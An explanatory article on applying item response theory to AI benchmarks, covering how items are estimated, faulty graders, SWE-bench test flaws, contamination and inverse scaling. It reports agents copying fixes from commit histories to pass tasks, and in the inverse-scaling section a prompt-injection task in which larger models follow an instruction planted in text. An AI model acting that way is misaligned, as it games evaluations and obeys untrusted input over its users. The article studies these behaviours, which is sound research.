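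Another check examines a fitted model's residuals, the differences between observed and predicted results, in each ability group. Suppose the 1PL gives each of ten strong agents an 80% chance of passing a task, but only three pass. The expected number is eight with a standard deviation of 1.26, so the result is about four standard deviations too low. If ten weak agents each have a 20% chance and five pass, the result is 2.4 standard deviations above the expected two.

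These residuals are good evidence against the 1PL's curve for that task, but much weaker evidence that the true curve falls as ability rises. The weak agents passed 50% of the time and the strong ones 30%, but with ten agents in each group, the 20-point difference has a standard error of about 21 points. A flat curve could easily have produced the same residuals. It takes far less data to show that a task separates models poorly than to show that weaker models are more likely to pass it.

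### How many models an estimate needs

The number of models sets a limit on how well any fit can detect a falling curve. The following table gives the smallest standard error that an estimate of discrimination could have if the true value were near zero, half the models passed the item, each model had one run, and their abilities had a standard deviation of 1. It also shows how low the estimate would have to be before a test at the 5% level distinguished it from a flat curve:

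| Models | Standard error | Estimate must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.58 | −1.13 |
| 30 | 0.37 | −0.72 |
| 170 | 0.15 | −0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | −0.12 |

These figures are optimistic because they treat the models' abilities as known exactly. Even so, with 30 models, a sound item with a discrimination of 0.5 would get a negative estimate about one time in ten, so the sign alone is poor evidence of a reversal. Applying the stricter cut-off to every item would still produce false alarms. If all 165 GAIA items were flat, about four would fall below it by chance.

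Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, studied estimation error more broadly. They took item parameters and distributions of ability from six language-model benchmarks and used them to simulate tables of results under three common IRT models. Because the researchers chose the true values, they could check how well each estimation tool recovered them. They compared four tools across 18,000 conditions:

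- Marginal maximum likelihood estimates the item parameters by averaging over an assumed distribution of ability, usually a normal one.
- Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws thousands of sets of parameter values in proportion to how plausible the data make them, so the spread of the draws shows the uncertainty.
- Variational inference replaces that sampling with a simpler and faster approximation.
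- The neural pseudo-Siamese estimator, which Zhou and colleagues proposed, uses neural networks to predict the parameters.

Classical estimators can become too slow for large benchmarks. Scalable estimators can handle them, but Jiang and colleagues found that their model rankings and item parameters can be unreliable when there are few models or the models' abilities are not normally distributed. The simulated results follow standard IRT models, so these errors arise even when the IRT assumptions hold. Real results that include items stronger models are less likely to pass would add further errors.

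AI benchmarks often have both problems. Zhou and colleagues fitted their method to 12 AI models' responses on 41,871 items. It gives single best estimates without margins of error, which *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) tries to add. Abilities may also be clustered, for example when a benchmark tests only frontier models and much smaller ones. If an item's difficulty falls between the two groups, there are no results near that difficulty from which to estimate how steeply the item's curve rises.

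Human test data often depart from normality too. Lee (2026), in *How Common Are Estimated Latent-Distribution Departures From Normality?*, refitted 504 human data sets without assuming a normal distribution. Reliability usually changed little when Lee kept the item parameters fixed, but it changed more in some data sets when Lee refitted those parameters too.

Agent benchmarks have few enough tasks that fitting speed should rarely be an obstacle. Sun and colleagues fitted the 1PL with MCMC to all 25 of their benchmarks, including the four agentic ones, and every fit passed the standard convergence checks. Those checks confirm that the sampling reached the estimates the 1PL implies, but they don't test whether the 1PL's rising curves describe the tasks correctly.

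### What priors fix and what they hide

Priors make small tables more usable. In the split-half test of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, they helped the steepest-looking items keep their discrimination on HarmBench (76% instead of 38%) about as much as on AdvBench. Much of the loss without priors comes from selection, because the steepest-looking items look that way partly by luck, which does not repeat in the other half. An evaluator who picks the items with the most negative discrimination will have the same problem, so those suspect items also need testing on models that were not used to choose them.

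But that test used a log-normal prior on discrimination, which steadied the estimates but excluded every falling curve. A normal prior centred on a positive value would steady the estimates and still allow falling curves, though some of the negative estimates would be only noise.

A prior can also outweigh the models' answers, as Dhar and colleagues found in their initial 2PL and 3PL fits, which used variational inference. They switched to a method that searches directly for the most probable parameter values.

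Difficulty is easier to estimate than discrimination. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) analysed 1,000 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, and estimated the difficulty of its 14,042 items separately from two random halves of the models. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.992. Sun and colleagues had only twelve models. When they removed one model at a time from their non-agentic benchmarks and estimated the difficulties again, the new estimates had an average correlation of at least 0.97 with the originals. This test is less demanding because each new estimate still uses eleven of the twelve models, and it does not cover discrimination.

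Dhar and colleagues compared how consistent the two parameters are across languages, using about 100 models and translated benchmarks. On a set of mathematics problems in eleven languages, agreement between languages was 0.53 for the 2PL's difficulties and 0.19 for its discriminations, on a scale from 0 to 1. Within each language, separate fits to two halves of the models agreed well, so the researchers attribute the instability to translation rather than noise. An item's discrimination may therefore depend partly on its wording, which is a reason for caution about reading a weak or negative value as a fact about the skill being tested.

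### The dispute over 1PL and 2PL

Researchers disagree about whether AI benchmarks need a separate discrimination for each item. Sun and colleagues compared item response models by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards fit to the data and penalises extra parameters. The 1PL had the better BIC on 21 of their 25 benchmarks. The safety study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues seems to conflict with this result because its likelihood-ratio tests rejected the 1PL every time, but the 1PL has the better BIC on seven of its eight benchmarks.

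Both criteria use twice the gain in log-likelihood when each item gets its own discrimination, but they differ in how large this quantity must be. If all the discriminations were equal, chance alone would produce about 1 for each extra parameter, and the likelihood-ratio test measures whether the total is too far above that to be luck. BIC requires log n for each extra parameter, where n is the number of models, which is 5.1 for the roughly 170 models in the safety study. The Akaike information criterion (AIC), a milder alternative, requires 2.

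On AdvBench, which has 520 items, the published AIC and BIC differences imply a total gain of about 2,045, or 3.9 per item. If all items had equal discrimination, the expected total gain would be about 520, with a standard deviation of 32, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The gain per item is well above the 2 that AIC requires but below the 5.1 that BIC requires. On the other seven benchmarks, the gain ranges from 2.6 to 5.7 per item, and only Health-ORSC, a benchmark of health-related requests, exceeds BIC's requirement.

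Both results can therefore be right. The discriminations do differ, but 170 models are too few to justify, by BIC's standard, a separate estimate for every item. More models would favor the 2PL, because the part of the gain that is not due to chance grows in proportion to n, while BIC's penalty per parameter grows only as log n. About 270 similar models would be enough to give the 2PL the better BIC on AdvBench. With only 30, the gain would be about 1.5 per item, and the 1PL would score better on both criteria, even though the items were the same. Sun and colleagues had twelve models on most of their benchmarks. Running each model several times gave them somewhat more information than twelve single results, but with a table that small, one would expect the 1PL to be preferred whether or not discriminations differ.

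BIC is also a poor guide to individual items, because it adds up the gain over the whole benchmark. Suppose five of 300 items have falling curves, and a free slope would improve the fit by 30 on each of those five and by 1, the amount expected by chance, on each of the others. The total gain is 445, but with 170 models BIC requires about 1,540 to favor free slopes. It would therefore favor the 1PL despite the five falling curves. An evaluator can use the 1PL to rank models and estimate difficulties and still examine each item's slope separately.

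Fonseca Rivera and colleagues want the 2PL because they use discrimination to choose items for shorter tests. Dhar and colleagues tried this with their translated benchmarks, keeping the half of the items that were most informative under each IRT model. They then compared how AI models held out from the fitting ranked on the selected items and on the full benchmark. On the mathematics problems, the median correlation between the rankings was 0.97 with the 1PL and 0.95 with the 2PL. On a translated version of MMLU, it was 1.00 with the 1PL and 0.83 with the 2PL. The 2PL fitted the data better within most of the tests, but its extra parameter led to worse item selections.

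Agreement between 1PL rankings and raw scores should not count as evidence for the 1PL. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models prompts containing up to 12 simultaneous instructions and reports that a 1PL fit exactly preserved the models' raw-score ranking. When every model takes the same items, the 1PL's ability estimates depend only on the number of passes, so the two rankings have to match, even if stronger models were less likely to pass a third of the items.

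### Fits with several abilities

Item response theory can also represent reversals by giving each model more than one ability, because a model can then be weaker overall but stronger in the ability a task requires. Sun and colleagues tried fits with two and three abilities, but most failed to converge, meaning the software did not reach a stable answer.

Such failures are not surprising with so few models. A fit with two abilities has to estimate three numbers per item, two discriminations and a difficulty, from only twelve pass rates, one for each model. It also has to estimate two abilities for every model. Rotating the axes of the ability space leaves the predictions unchanged, much as a change of sign does in the 2PL, so repeated runs can end on different axes unless the researchers fix them in advance. A failure to converge is therefore not evidence that one ability is enough.

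Larger tables make these fits possible. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted models with up to four abilities to 134 language models and 5,055 items, using constraints to fix the axes and a prior on the loadings. The largest fit had about 25,000 parameters. A model with that many parameters will always fit its own data better than a simpler one, so they also judged each fit by how well it predicted the results of language models left out of the fitting. The study of text detectors likewise left out part of its data to choose among fits with two to fifteen abilities.

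### Related models are not separate test-takers

Exam statistics usually treat test-takers as independent, but AI models share training data, architectures and sometimes weights, so counting the rows of a results table overstates how much evidence it contains. The 1,000 models in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* have 869 distinct sets of weights and cover only 50 combinations of model family and size. Of the 192 models in the safety study, 122 came from seven developers, and 36 of those were Alibaba's Qwen models. Two entries in that study gave such similar answers that they were probably the same model under different names.

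A standard formula from survey statistics roughly estimates the loss. A sample of n in groups of m, with a correlation of r between results within a group, is equivalent to n/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent observations. Thirty agents from six families of five, with a correlation of 0.5 within each family, are equivalent to about ten independent agents. Agents that combine one model with different scaffolds also form a correlated group.

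A task's pass rate can appear to fall as ability rises because the strongest models are related. If one developer's training data teach a habit that makes models fail one kind of task, and that developer's models take the top five places, all five will fail the task while weaker models from other developers pass it. The habit may be real and worth knowing about, but because all five failures come from it, they are not evidence that greater ability in general makes the task harder to pass.

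Extra runs do not solve this. Takayama and Shimizu point out that querying the same model repeatedly reduces the noise in its results but does not add a new test-taker. They also warn that their standard errors assume independence, which related models violate.

Random split-half tests also miss the problem, because members of the same family end up in both halves. With 1,000 models and only 50 combinations of family and size, nearly every combination will appear in both halves, so the correlation of 0.992 shows how stable the difficulties are for more models of the same kinds. It could be lower for a new family. A stricter test would estimate an item's curve from some developers' models, then check whether the curve also falls for the other developers' models. With agent benchmarks, that may leave only a handful of developers on each side, too few to confirm any but the most extreme reversals.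 Reading a suspicious task and its grader is often a quicker way to settle the question.

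## When is the task itself at fault?

A grader can reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one. Let q be the chance that a model's answer is correct, f the chance that the grader rejects a correct answer, and g the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The model's chance of a pass is then

P = q(1 − f) + (1 − q)g = g + q(1 − f − g)

Suppose more able models are correct more often, so q rises with ability. If f = 0.5 and g = 0.1, raising q by ten percentage points raises P by only four. The item's response curve is flatter than it should be, but it still rises. It falls only if f and g sum to more than 1.

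A wrong answer key can make weaker models pass a task more often than stronger ones. On a yes-or-no question with the wrong key, the grader rejects every correct answer and accepts every wrong one. A model that answers correctly with probability q therefore passes with probability P = 1 − q, and a discrimination of 1 becomes −1. On a four-option question, the grader accepts only the wrong answers that match the key. If a model's errors are spread evenly across the three wrong options, a third of its wrong answers pass (g = 1/3). A weak model that is right 40% of the time then passes 20% of the time, while a strong model that is right 85% of the time passes 5% of the time.

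On an open-ended task, by contrast, a wrong answer will almost never match a wrong key by luck, so every model fails and the task produces no reversals. A faulty open-ended task can favour weaker models only if the grader's error rates differ between models. If a strong model is correct 90% of the time but the grader rejects 70% of its correct answers, it passes 27% of the time. A weak model that is correct 50% of the time and has only 20% of its correct answers rejected passes 40% of the time.

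### Mislabelled items in a controlled test

In *β³-IRT*, Chen, Silva Filho and colleagues (2019) created faulty items on purpose. Their items included images of handwritten 3s and 5s. They flipped the labels on 20% of the test images and recorded the probability that each of twelve classifiers gave to the labelled digit. Their version of IRT allows discrimination to be positive or negative. Most items with negative discrimination were mislabelled, and when the researchers repeated the fit without flipped labels, no item had negative discrimination.

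This was close to an ideal case. There were only two digits to choose from, so a flipped label exactly reversed right and wrong, and the classifiers had learned from clean data. When the training data also contained many wrong labels, every classifier's ability fell, which made the method worse at finding wrong labels in the test. Evaluators of language models cannot be sure that the training data was clean.

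The same researchers also fitted their model to students' answers from 33 online courses, and about 10% of the questions had negative discrimination. They suggest that some of this was noise, because students sometimes clicked through questions just to see the next one or lent their accounts to others. A sound question can therefore have negative discrimination because of how people or models took the test.

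### Finding faulty questions in real benchmarks

In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues looked for faulty questions in nine real benchmarks and asked reviewers to check what they found. Their method assumes that response curves rise, meaning that a model's chance of passing each item increases with its ability. Strong models then tend to pass both of any two items, so results on the two should never be negatively correlated across models, except by chance. The researchers derive this from the Rasch model, but their proof requires only a single ability, local independence and rising curves, so it also covers the 2PL with positive discrimination.

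They calculated three statistics for each question:

- The average tetrachoric correlation with the other questions. This treats each pass or fail as a hidden continuous score with a cut-off, and estimates the correlation between the hidden scores.
- The scalability of the question, a relative of Mokken's H, which compares its covariance with the other questions to what chance would produce.
- The correlation between passing the question and the model's total score. The total includes the question itself, which pushes this figure up slightly.

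A negative value on any of them is a reason to inspect the question. The results came from HELM, a public leaderboard for language models.

| Benchmark | Questions | Models | Who reviewed the suspicious questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 997 | 90 | psychologist specialising in mathematics assessment |
| MMLU high-school mathematics | 271 | 79 | the same psychologist |
| AIR-Bench (AI safety) | 5,693 | 41 | one of the benchmark's creators |
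| ThaiExam | 560 | 40 | native Thai speaker |
| MedQA | 998 | 91 | two licensed medical professionals |
| MMLU clinical knowledge | 252 | 79 | the same two professionals |
| MMLU professional medicine | 261 | 79 | the same two professionals |
| OpenBookQA (general science) | 500 | 91 | checked against public sources such as Wikipedia |
| Five other MMLU subjects | 565 | 79 | checked against public sources |

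On each of nine benchmarks, reviewers examined the 50 questions with the most suspicious tetrachoric correlations. On the benchmark with the highest rate of real flaws, 42 of the 50 (84%) had them. To judge these rates, we need to know how many flaws a reviewer would find without the statistics. When people inspected the first 100 questions of GSM8K, about 30 were invalid, nearly all because of the automatic grader, so 50 questions chosen at random might contain about 15 invalid ones.

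The GSM8K grader took the last number in a response and compared it literally with the answer key. On a question whose answer is seven dollars, it accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00", although the question itself writes prices with two decimal places. Errors like this penalise models for their formatting habits, and the effect can be large. DeepSeek-R1 went from the third-lowest score to the second-highest after an earlier team revised GSM8K.

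Understanding a question can lower a model's score. One AIR-Bench prompt, written in mock slang, asks for a story about a "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur" who schemes to get ahead. "Bird" here means a woman, so the prompt invites a negative stereotype. Models that missed the slang and wrote about actual birds scored better. In one ThaiExam question, the correct answer was seven nouns, but the option marked correct was three because the software that read the scanned pages had mistaken the Thai numeral for seven for the one for three.

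The statistics also missed some faulty questions. Truong and colleagues tested whether they could find 88 GSM8K questions that an earlier human review had identified as invalid. Many of the 88 ranked among the most suspicious questions on each statistic, but checking further down the rankings turned up few more, and different statistics missed different ones. The team's reviewer also used the statistics to find 16 invalid questions that the earlier review had overlooked. But no statistic of this kind can flag a question that every model fails, because the scores on it don't vary and so can't correlate with anything.

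More models from more developers made the flags more accurate. The researchers recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. Many agent benchmarks cannot meet this standard.

### Evidence that negative discrimination can mislead

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, had less success with a similar statistic. Across 70 language models, they measured each item's discrimination as the correlation between models' results on it and their overall results. They read the items with negative discrimination and found no clear pattern on most benchmarks. The exception was HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text. Its low-discrimination items tended to have shorter prompts, without the formatting tags found in other items.

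They printed the three GSM8K questions with the lowest discrimination, and all three answer keys are correct. In the question with the lowest value, −0.26, Vanessa runs 4 miles, which is twice as far as Aaron, and Aaron runs each mile twice as fast as she does. He finishes in 16 minutes, so he runs 2 miles at 8 minutes a mile. Vanessa therefore takes 16 minutes a mile, or 64 minutes in total, which matches the key. If none of GSM8K's 1,319 questions had any relation to overall performance, about 18 would have a value that low by chance.

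Chance is a much less likely explanation on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, where the lowest value is −0.69. One question, with a value of −0.54, names carnivores and omnivores as consumers and asks which two other organisms are also consumers. Only five of the 70 models chose the answer marked correct, "parasites and herbivores". A reader could defend another option, "decomposers and herbivores", because decomposers feed on other organisms' remains.

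These findings are compatible with those of Truong and colleagues, whose reviewers judged each question separately. A search for patterns would miss faults such as a misread numeral and a misunderstood slang word, because they have nothing in common. Many of the GSM8K faults also came from HELM's grader and would disappear with a different one. A negative value is a good reason to read a question, but not enough to conclude that the question is faulty.

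Madaan and colleagues also found that discrimination depends on which models take the test. They compared the 14 strongest models with the other 56, and items that separated the weaker models well often did not separate the stronger ones. When they divided the models at random instead, the two groups' discrimination values agreed better. Flags based on last year's models may therefore be out of date. Truong and colleagues recommend adding new models every quarter.

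### Tests that reject correct work

Agentic tasks usually have many correct solutions, but their tests are often based on just one. SWE-bench gives an agent a bug report and a code repository, then grades its patch (the changes it makes to the code) with hidden tests from the fix that human developers made. The tests may depend on choices the developers made that are not in the bug report.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests enforced one particular implementation. In 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the description did not request. The remaining 5.1% had other problems. The engineers did not review the other 362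 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so their findings imply that at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are flawed.

One task asks for a change to how the tool pylint draws diagrams of a program. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name appears nowhere in the task description. An agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before any test runs. Another task describes one bug in a mathematics library, but its tests come from a fix for three bugs, so agents that fix only the described bug fail.

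*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) extended the search to whole benchmarks. Aggarwal and Hu gave two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each task's description and tests, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They flagged a task as overspecified only if both models expected the tests to reject some reasonable fixes. On tasks whose status was already clear, this method caught 89% of the overspecified ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks in its successor, SWE-bench Pro.

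The 30 best submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average, compared with 88% of the others. Flagged tasks might be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the requirements that the task descriptions did not specify. They then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests of the fix, and 61% passed.

Loosening any test lets more patches pass, including wrong ones. As a control, the researchers had the AI loosen one requirement on each of 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the patches that had failed then passed. Most of these newly passing patches came from five tasks. On four of the five, the patches that Aggarwal and Hu inspected had missed a case that the original test was right to check. The 61% therefore probably includes some incorrect patches too.

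A strict test that rejected the same share of every agent's correct fixes would flatten the response curve without causing reversals. But a correct fix passes only if the agent happens to make the same arbitrary choices as the original developer, and agents differ in how often they do. When Aggarwal and Hu counted the newly passing patches as solved, the 30 submissions gained between 33 and 60 tasks each, and 28 of them changed rank. These gains are upper bounds, and ranks change easily when scores are close, but the uneven gains suggest that strict tests lower some agents' scores more than others'.

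OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the better benchmark in February 2026. By July the company had reviewed it too and estimated that about 30% of its public tasks were broken. OpenAI has since withdrawn its endorsement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

### Tests that accept incomplete work, and unstable environments

Other tests are too weak. In *SWE-ABS* (2026), Yu, Cao and colleagues report that some tests never run the code that a patch affects, while others run it but check only superficial behaviour. The researchers wrote new tests for the untested code, then generated plausible but wrong patches and wrote tests to reject those too. Of 11,041 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified, 2,184 (20%) failed the stronger tests. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an earlier study of three systems in which an average of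 7.8% of passing patches were wrong.

Weak tests can produce a reversal when they pass a weaker agent's partial fix, while a stronger agent's more thorough fix fails because it changes something that a strict test forbids. Strengthening weak tests can also make them too strict. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that Yu and colleagues inspected their strengthened tests before the main evaluation and found that, on 53 of the 500 tasks, some of the new tests were tied to the behaviour of the original fix. They revised or removed those tests.

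The environment can also be at fault. In the original SWE-bench, some tests could fail because of the operating system or Python version, regardless of what the agent did. If all agents use the same broken environment, they all fail, so there is no reversal. If the fault is intermittent, it looks like ordinary variation between runs. A faulty environment causes a persistent reversal only when conditions differ between agents, for example when evaluators test them on different machines.

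Evaluators can answer many of these questions from saved patches, without new agent runs. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 did worse than a weaker model on the ExpertCrowd-SWE task about cancelled jobs. An evaluator could find the check that rejected its five patches, see whether the task description states the requirement it tests, and regrade the patches with that check loosened. If the description does state the requirement, the model missed it and the reversal is real.

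### Solutions from memory

A weaker model may also pass a hard item because it saw the solution during training, which evaluators call contamination. Suppose a task has a difficulty of 3, and two models have abilities of 0 and 1. Under the 1PL, the weaker model has a 5% chance of passing and the stronger one a 12% chance. If the weaker model has memorised the solution and recalls it 80% of the time, its chance rises to 81%, and it will pass while the stronger model fails in about 71% of paired runs. Repeating the runs will not remove this reversal, because the weaker model has the same memorised solution in every run.

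The four-parameter model that Zhou and colleagues used in *Lost in Benchmarks?* can show traces of contamination, but only indirectly. It gives each item a guessing floor that is the same for every model. If three of their twelve models, spread across the range of ability, had memorised the answer to a question that the others could not solve, the fitted floor would tend to be near 0.25. That is the normal rate of guessing on a four-option question, but it would be a warning sign on a free-answer question. If the weakest three had memorised the answer, the pass rate would fall as ability rose, which the four-parameter model cannot represent. Person-fit statistics are better suited to detecting contamination because they can identify improbable passes by a particular model.

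Contamination can also favour stronger models, since newer models may have trained on more copies of a public benchmark. A contaminated item then appears to discriminate very well between weaker and stronger models, although it partly tests memory.

OpenAI found direct evidence of memorisation in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, has tests that require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly request. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, over up to 15 turns per task. Each model reproduced the original fix or specific wording from the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when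 given only its ID.

Memory is most useful on overspecified tasks, where a model may not be able to work out what the tests require by reasoning. A strong model that works from the description may write a good fix but fail because it chose a different name from the one the tests expect, while a weaker model that remembers the original fix can pass. But a pass on such a task does not prove memorisation. Aggarwal and Hu found a few overspecified tasks that nearly every top submission solved, which suggests that agents often make the expected choice anyway. To separate recall from inference, they propose asking models for the hidden details with and without access to the repository, and comparing models by release date.

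Agents can also find an existing solution during the test. The Decoder reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after it found that some models had copied fixes from the projects' commit histories. A weaker agent that searches the history can pass a task that a stronger agent tries to solve on its own and fails.

### The case against deleting every item that fits badly

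Deleting every item with negative discrimination would remove many faulty items, but also any sound items that reveal a weakness of strong models. Suppose a benchmark has 80 tasks of one kind and 20 of another. The stronger model passes 90% of the first kind and 20% of the second, while the weaker model passes 70% and 60%. Their overall scores are 76% and 68%. If other models follow the same pattern, the 20 tasks will have negative discrimination. Deleting them changes the scores to 90% and 70%, so the stronger model's lead grows from 8 points to 20, and the results no longer show its weakness on the second kind of task.

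The benchmark will then fit the 1PL or 2PL better, but this isn't evidence for the theory, because the evaluator has removed the results that contradicted it. The fit would improve even if every item were sound and the 1PL were true, since some items always fit badly by chance. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that choosing items for their high correlations can also leave redundant items that measure less than the benchmark was meant to.

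For example, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted a set of safety benchmarks together. An evaluator who pooled those benchmarks and deleted the items with negative loadings would discard much of OR-Bench-Hard, the benchmark that rewards answering harmless requests. The remaining items would favour models that refuse too much.

Madaan and colleagues tried milder pruning. They removed up to 20% of items, starting with those that discriminated least among the weaker models. This made the stronger models' results slightly less noisy, but it also shifted the models' estimated accuracy, and the researchers warn that the pruned benchmark may overstate what models can do.

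It is safer to delete or repair a task only for a fault that a reviewer can describe without knowing which models passed it. Reviewers should apply the same standard to tasks that strong models pass. OpenAI chose its 138 tasks because o3 often failed them, so its audit could find tests that wrongly rejected o3's work, but not tasks that o3 passed every time only because the tests were weak. Corrections based on such a sample will mostly raise o3's score. Yu and colleagues started from patches that had passed, so their corrections could only lower scores. A fair revision requires checking for both kinds of error and keeping any task that survives review, even if stronger models are less likely to pass it.

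## Can greater ability make a task harder to pass?

Stronger models may be less likely to pass a task even when its answer key is correct and its grader is fair. This happens when a skill that usually helps produces the wrong answer. One multiple-choice question asks what a beagle is *not* a type of, and offers "dog" and "pigeon". A very weak model cannot follow the format, so it guesses and is right about half the time. A better model can identify a beagle as a dog but fails to account for the "not", so it nearly always answers "dog". A still better model accounts for the "not" and answers "pigeon".

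The question comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest whose results McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) published in *Inverse Scaling*. They call the easier question that the model answers by mistake a distractor task. Suppose a model solves the real question with probability t. When it doesn't, it falls for the distractor with probability d, and otherwise guesses between the two options. Its chance of passing is

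P = t + (1 − t)(1 − d)/2

| Model | Solves the real question (t) | Falls for the distractor (d) | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0 | 0.1 | 45% |
| Middling | 0.1 | 0.9 | 14.5% |
| Strong | 0.9 | 0.9 | 90.5% |

As ability rises, t and d never fall, but the pass rate falls and then recovers. A single ability can therefore produce a falling response curve. Most agentic tasks leave little room for guessing, so the weakest agents start near 0% instead of 50%. On those tasks the curve has to rise before it can fall, which means middling agents must be able to pass the task and stronger agents must then take a different approach.

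### The Inverse Scaling Prize

The contest was for tasks on which larger language models do worse. It received 99 submissions and awarded 11 prizes. McKenzie and colleagues tested the entries on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind whose training compute ranged from 10^18 to 10^23 operations. Some of the models were private, so entrants could not tailor their tasks to them. To rule out wrong answer keys, the organisers had people answer a sample of questions from each winning task, and these answers matched the key at least 98% of the time.

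The organisers suggest four causes:

- Memorised text can override an instruction. In Memo Trap, a model must complete "Absence makes the heart grow" so that the quote ends in "heavy", and larger models prefer "fonder".
- Models can imitate human mistakes. Modus Tollens tests a valid form of argument that people often judge wrongly.
- A distractor task can replace the real one, as in the beagle question.
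- Correct examples can mislead. Hindsight Neglect asks whether a bet was worth taking, given the odds. In every example the good bets won and the bad ones lost, but in the final question the outcome goes the other way. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models start near chance on this task and fall below it at about 10^22 operations.

The weakest models often needed no skill to pass. In the Modus Tollens task, the correct answer is always "Yes", and most model families' accuracy fell from almost 100% to almost 0% as model size increased. A model that says "Yes" to everything gets full marks, so the small models' high scores are not evidence that they could follow the argument.

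The Prompt Injection task is closer to what happens with agents. The prompt tells the model to repeat or capitalise sentences and to ignore any instructions inside them. The last sentence contains an instruction, such as a request to list the Seven Dwarves. The smallest models could not copy the text. Models trained with about 10^21 operations could, but larger ones did worse again as they began to follow the inserted instruction. The contest scored models by the probability they gave to the correct text, so the results do not show how many would actually have followed the instruction.

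Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the 11 winning tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. As model size increased, performance still fell on four tasks, but it fell and then rose on six and rose throughout on one. With one worked example in the prompt, the curves for the four tasks that still showed a decline became U-shaped or flat. Wei and colleagues suggest that the largest models can ignore the distractor, which is the pattern in the table above, but they did not test this. They had only four sizes of PaLM, so each upturn depends on the largest one or two, and the largest model was often still no better than the smallest.

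### Answering when it would be better to decline

In *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, published in *Nature* in 2024, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues compared several families of language models. They found no level of difficulty, as judged by people, at which the larger models could be relied on to make no errors. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, who reviewed the paper for Science Media Centre Spain, noted that larger models tended to do better on hard tasks but became less reliable on simple ones, and often gave plausible wrong answers where they might have avoided the question. Zhou's team later collected dozens of similar examples from newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but describe them as anecdotal.

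On an ordinary benchmark, a model that starts answering questions it used to decline does not cause a reversal, because the grader fails both declined questions and wrong answers. A reversal can occur if wrong answers lose marks. Suppose the old model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and declines the rest, while the new one answers 60 correctly and 40 wrongly. If each error loses one mark, the old model scores 50 and the new one 20. A reversal can also occur when declining is the correct answer.

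*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,145 such items. The title comes from an example in which a user lives 50 metres from a car wash and asks whether to walk or drive there. Some models recommend walking because the car wash is so close, and overlook that the car has to be there too. In the benchmark items, the user's plan cannot work, and the prompt surrounds it with numbers that could lead a model to start calculating. A model passes if it identifies the problem and refuses to carry out the plan. Wu and colleagues call the tendency to follow the numbers salience bias.

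Among the 12 models tested, the generally stronger ones did better. Claude Opus 4.7 came first, avoiding 54.8% of the traps, and MiniMax-M2.7 came last with 8.8%. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro avoided only 14.4%, while its predecessor DeepSeek-R1 avoided 23.8%. With 1,145 items, sampling error is unlikely to explain that gap. The newer model overlooked the trap less often, carrying out the plan without comment on 51.8% of items compared with R1's 59.7%. But it recognised the problem and complied anyway on 33.2% of items, about twice as often as R1 (16.1%), so it did worse overall. Claude Opus 4.7, despite ranking first overall, avoided only 30.3% of the traps in which a tool lacks a property the job requires, while GPT-5.5 avoided 52.8%.

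Wu and colleagues also fitted the 1PL, whose curves always rise with ability, so their fit could not have revealed a trap that catches stronger models more often. They then measured how much each pair of models' failures overlapped, dividing the number of items that both failed by the number that at least one failed. The overlap was highest among weaker models, and Claude Opus 4.7 was the least similar to the others, which they take as evidence of different blind spots. But differences in how often the models fail could produce much of this pattern. If failures were random, two models that each fail 90% of items would have an overlap of 82%, while a model that fails 90% and one that fails 50% would have an overlap of 47%.

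Wu and colleagues also tested candidate items on a strong reasoning model, keeping natural-sounding ones that it failed and making others harder when it answered them correctly. This lowers that model's scores, and probably those of similar models, so the rankings may not hold for everyday questions. Telling models to check first whether a plan is feasible greatly improved the results, so much of the failure did not come from a lack of knowledge.

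### Longer reasoning and simple questions

Many current models can reason at length before they answer, and evaluators can control roughly how long. For *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which longer reasoning makes the same model worse. In one task, where the answer is always two, they tell the model that the user has an apple and an orange, add irrelevant statements about probability, and ask how many fruits there are.

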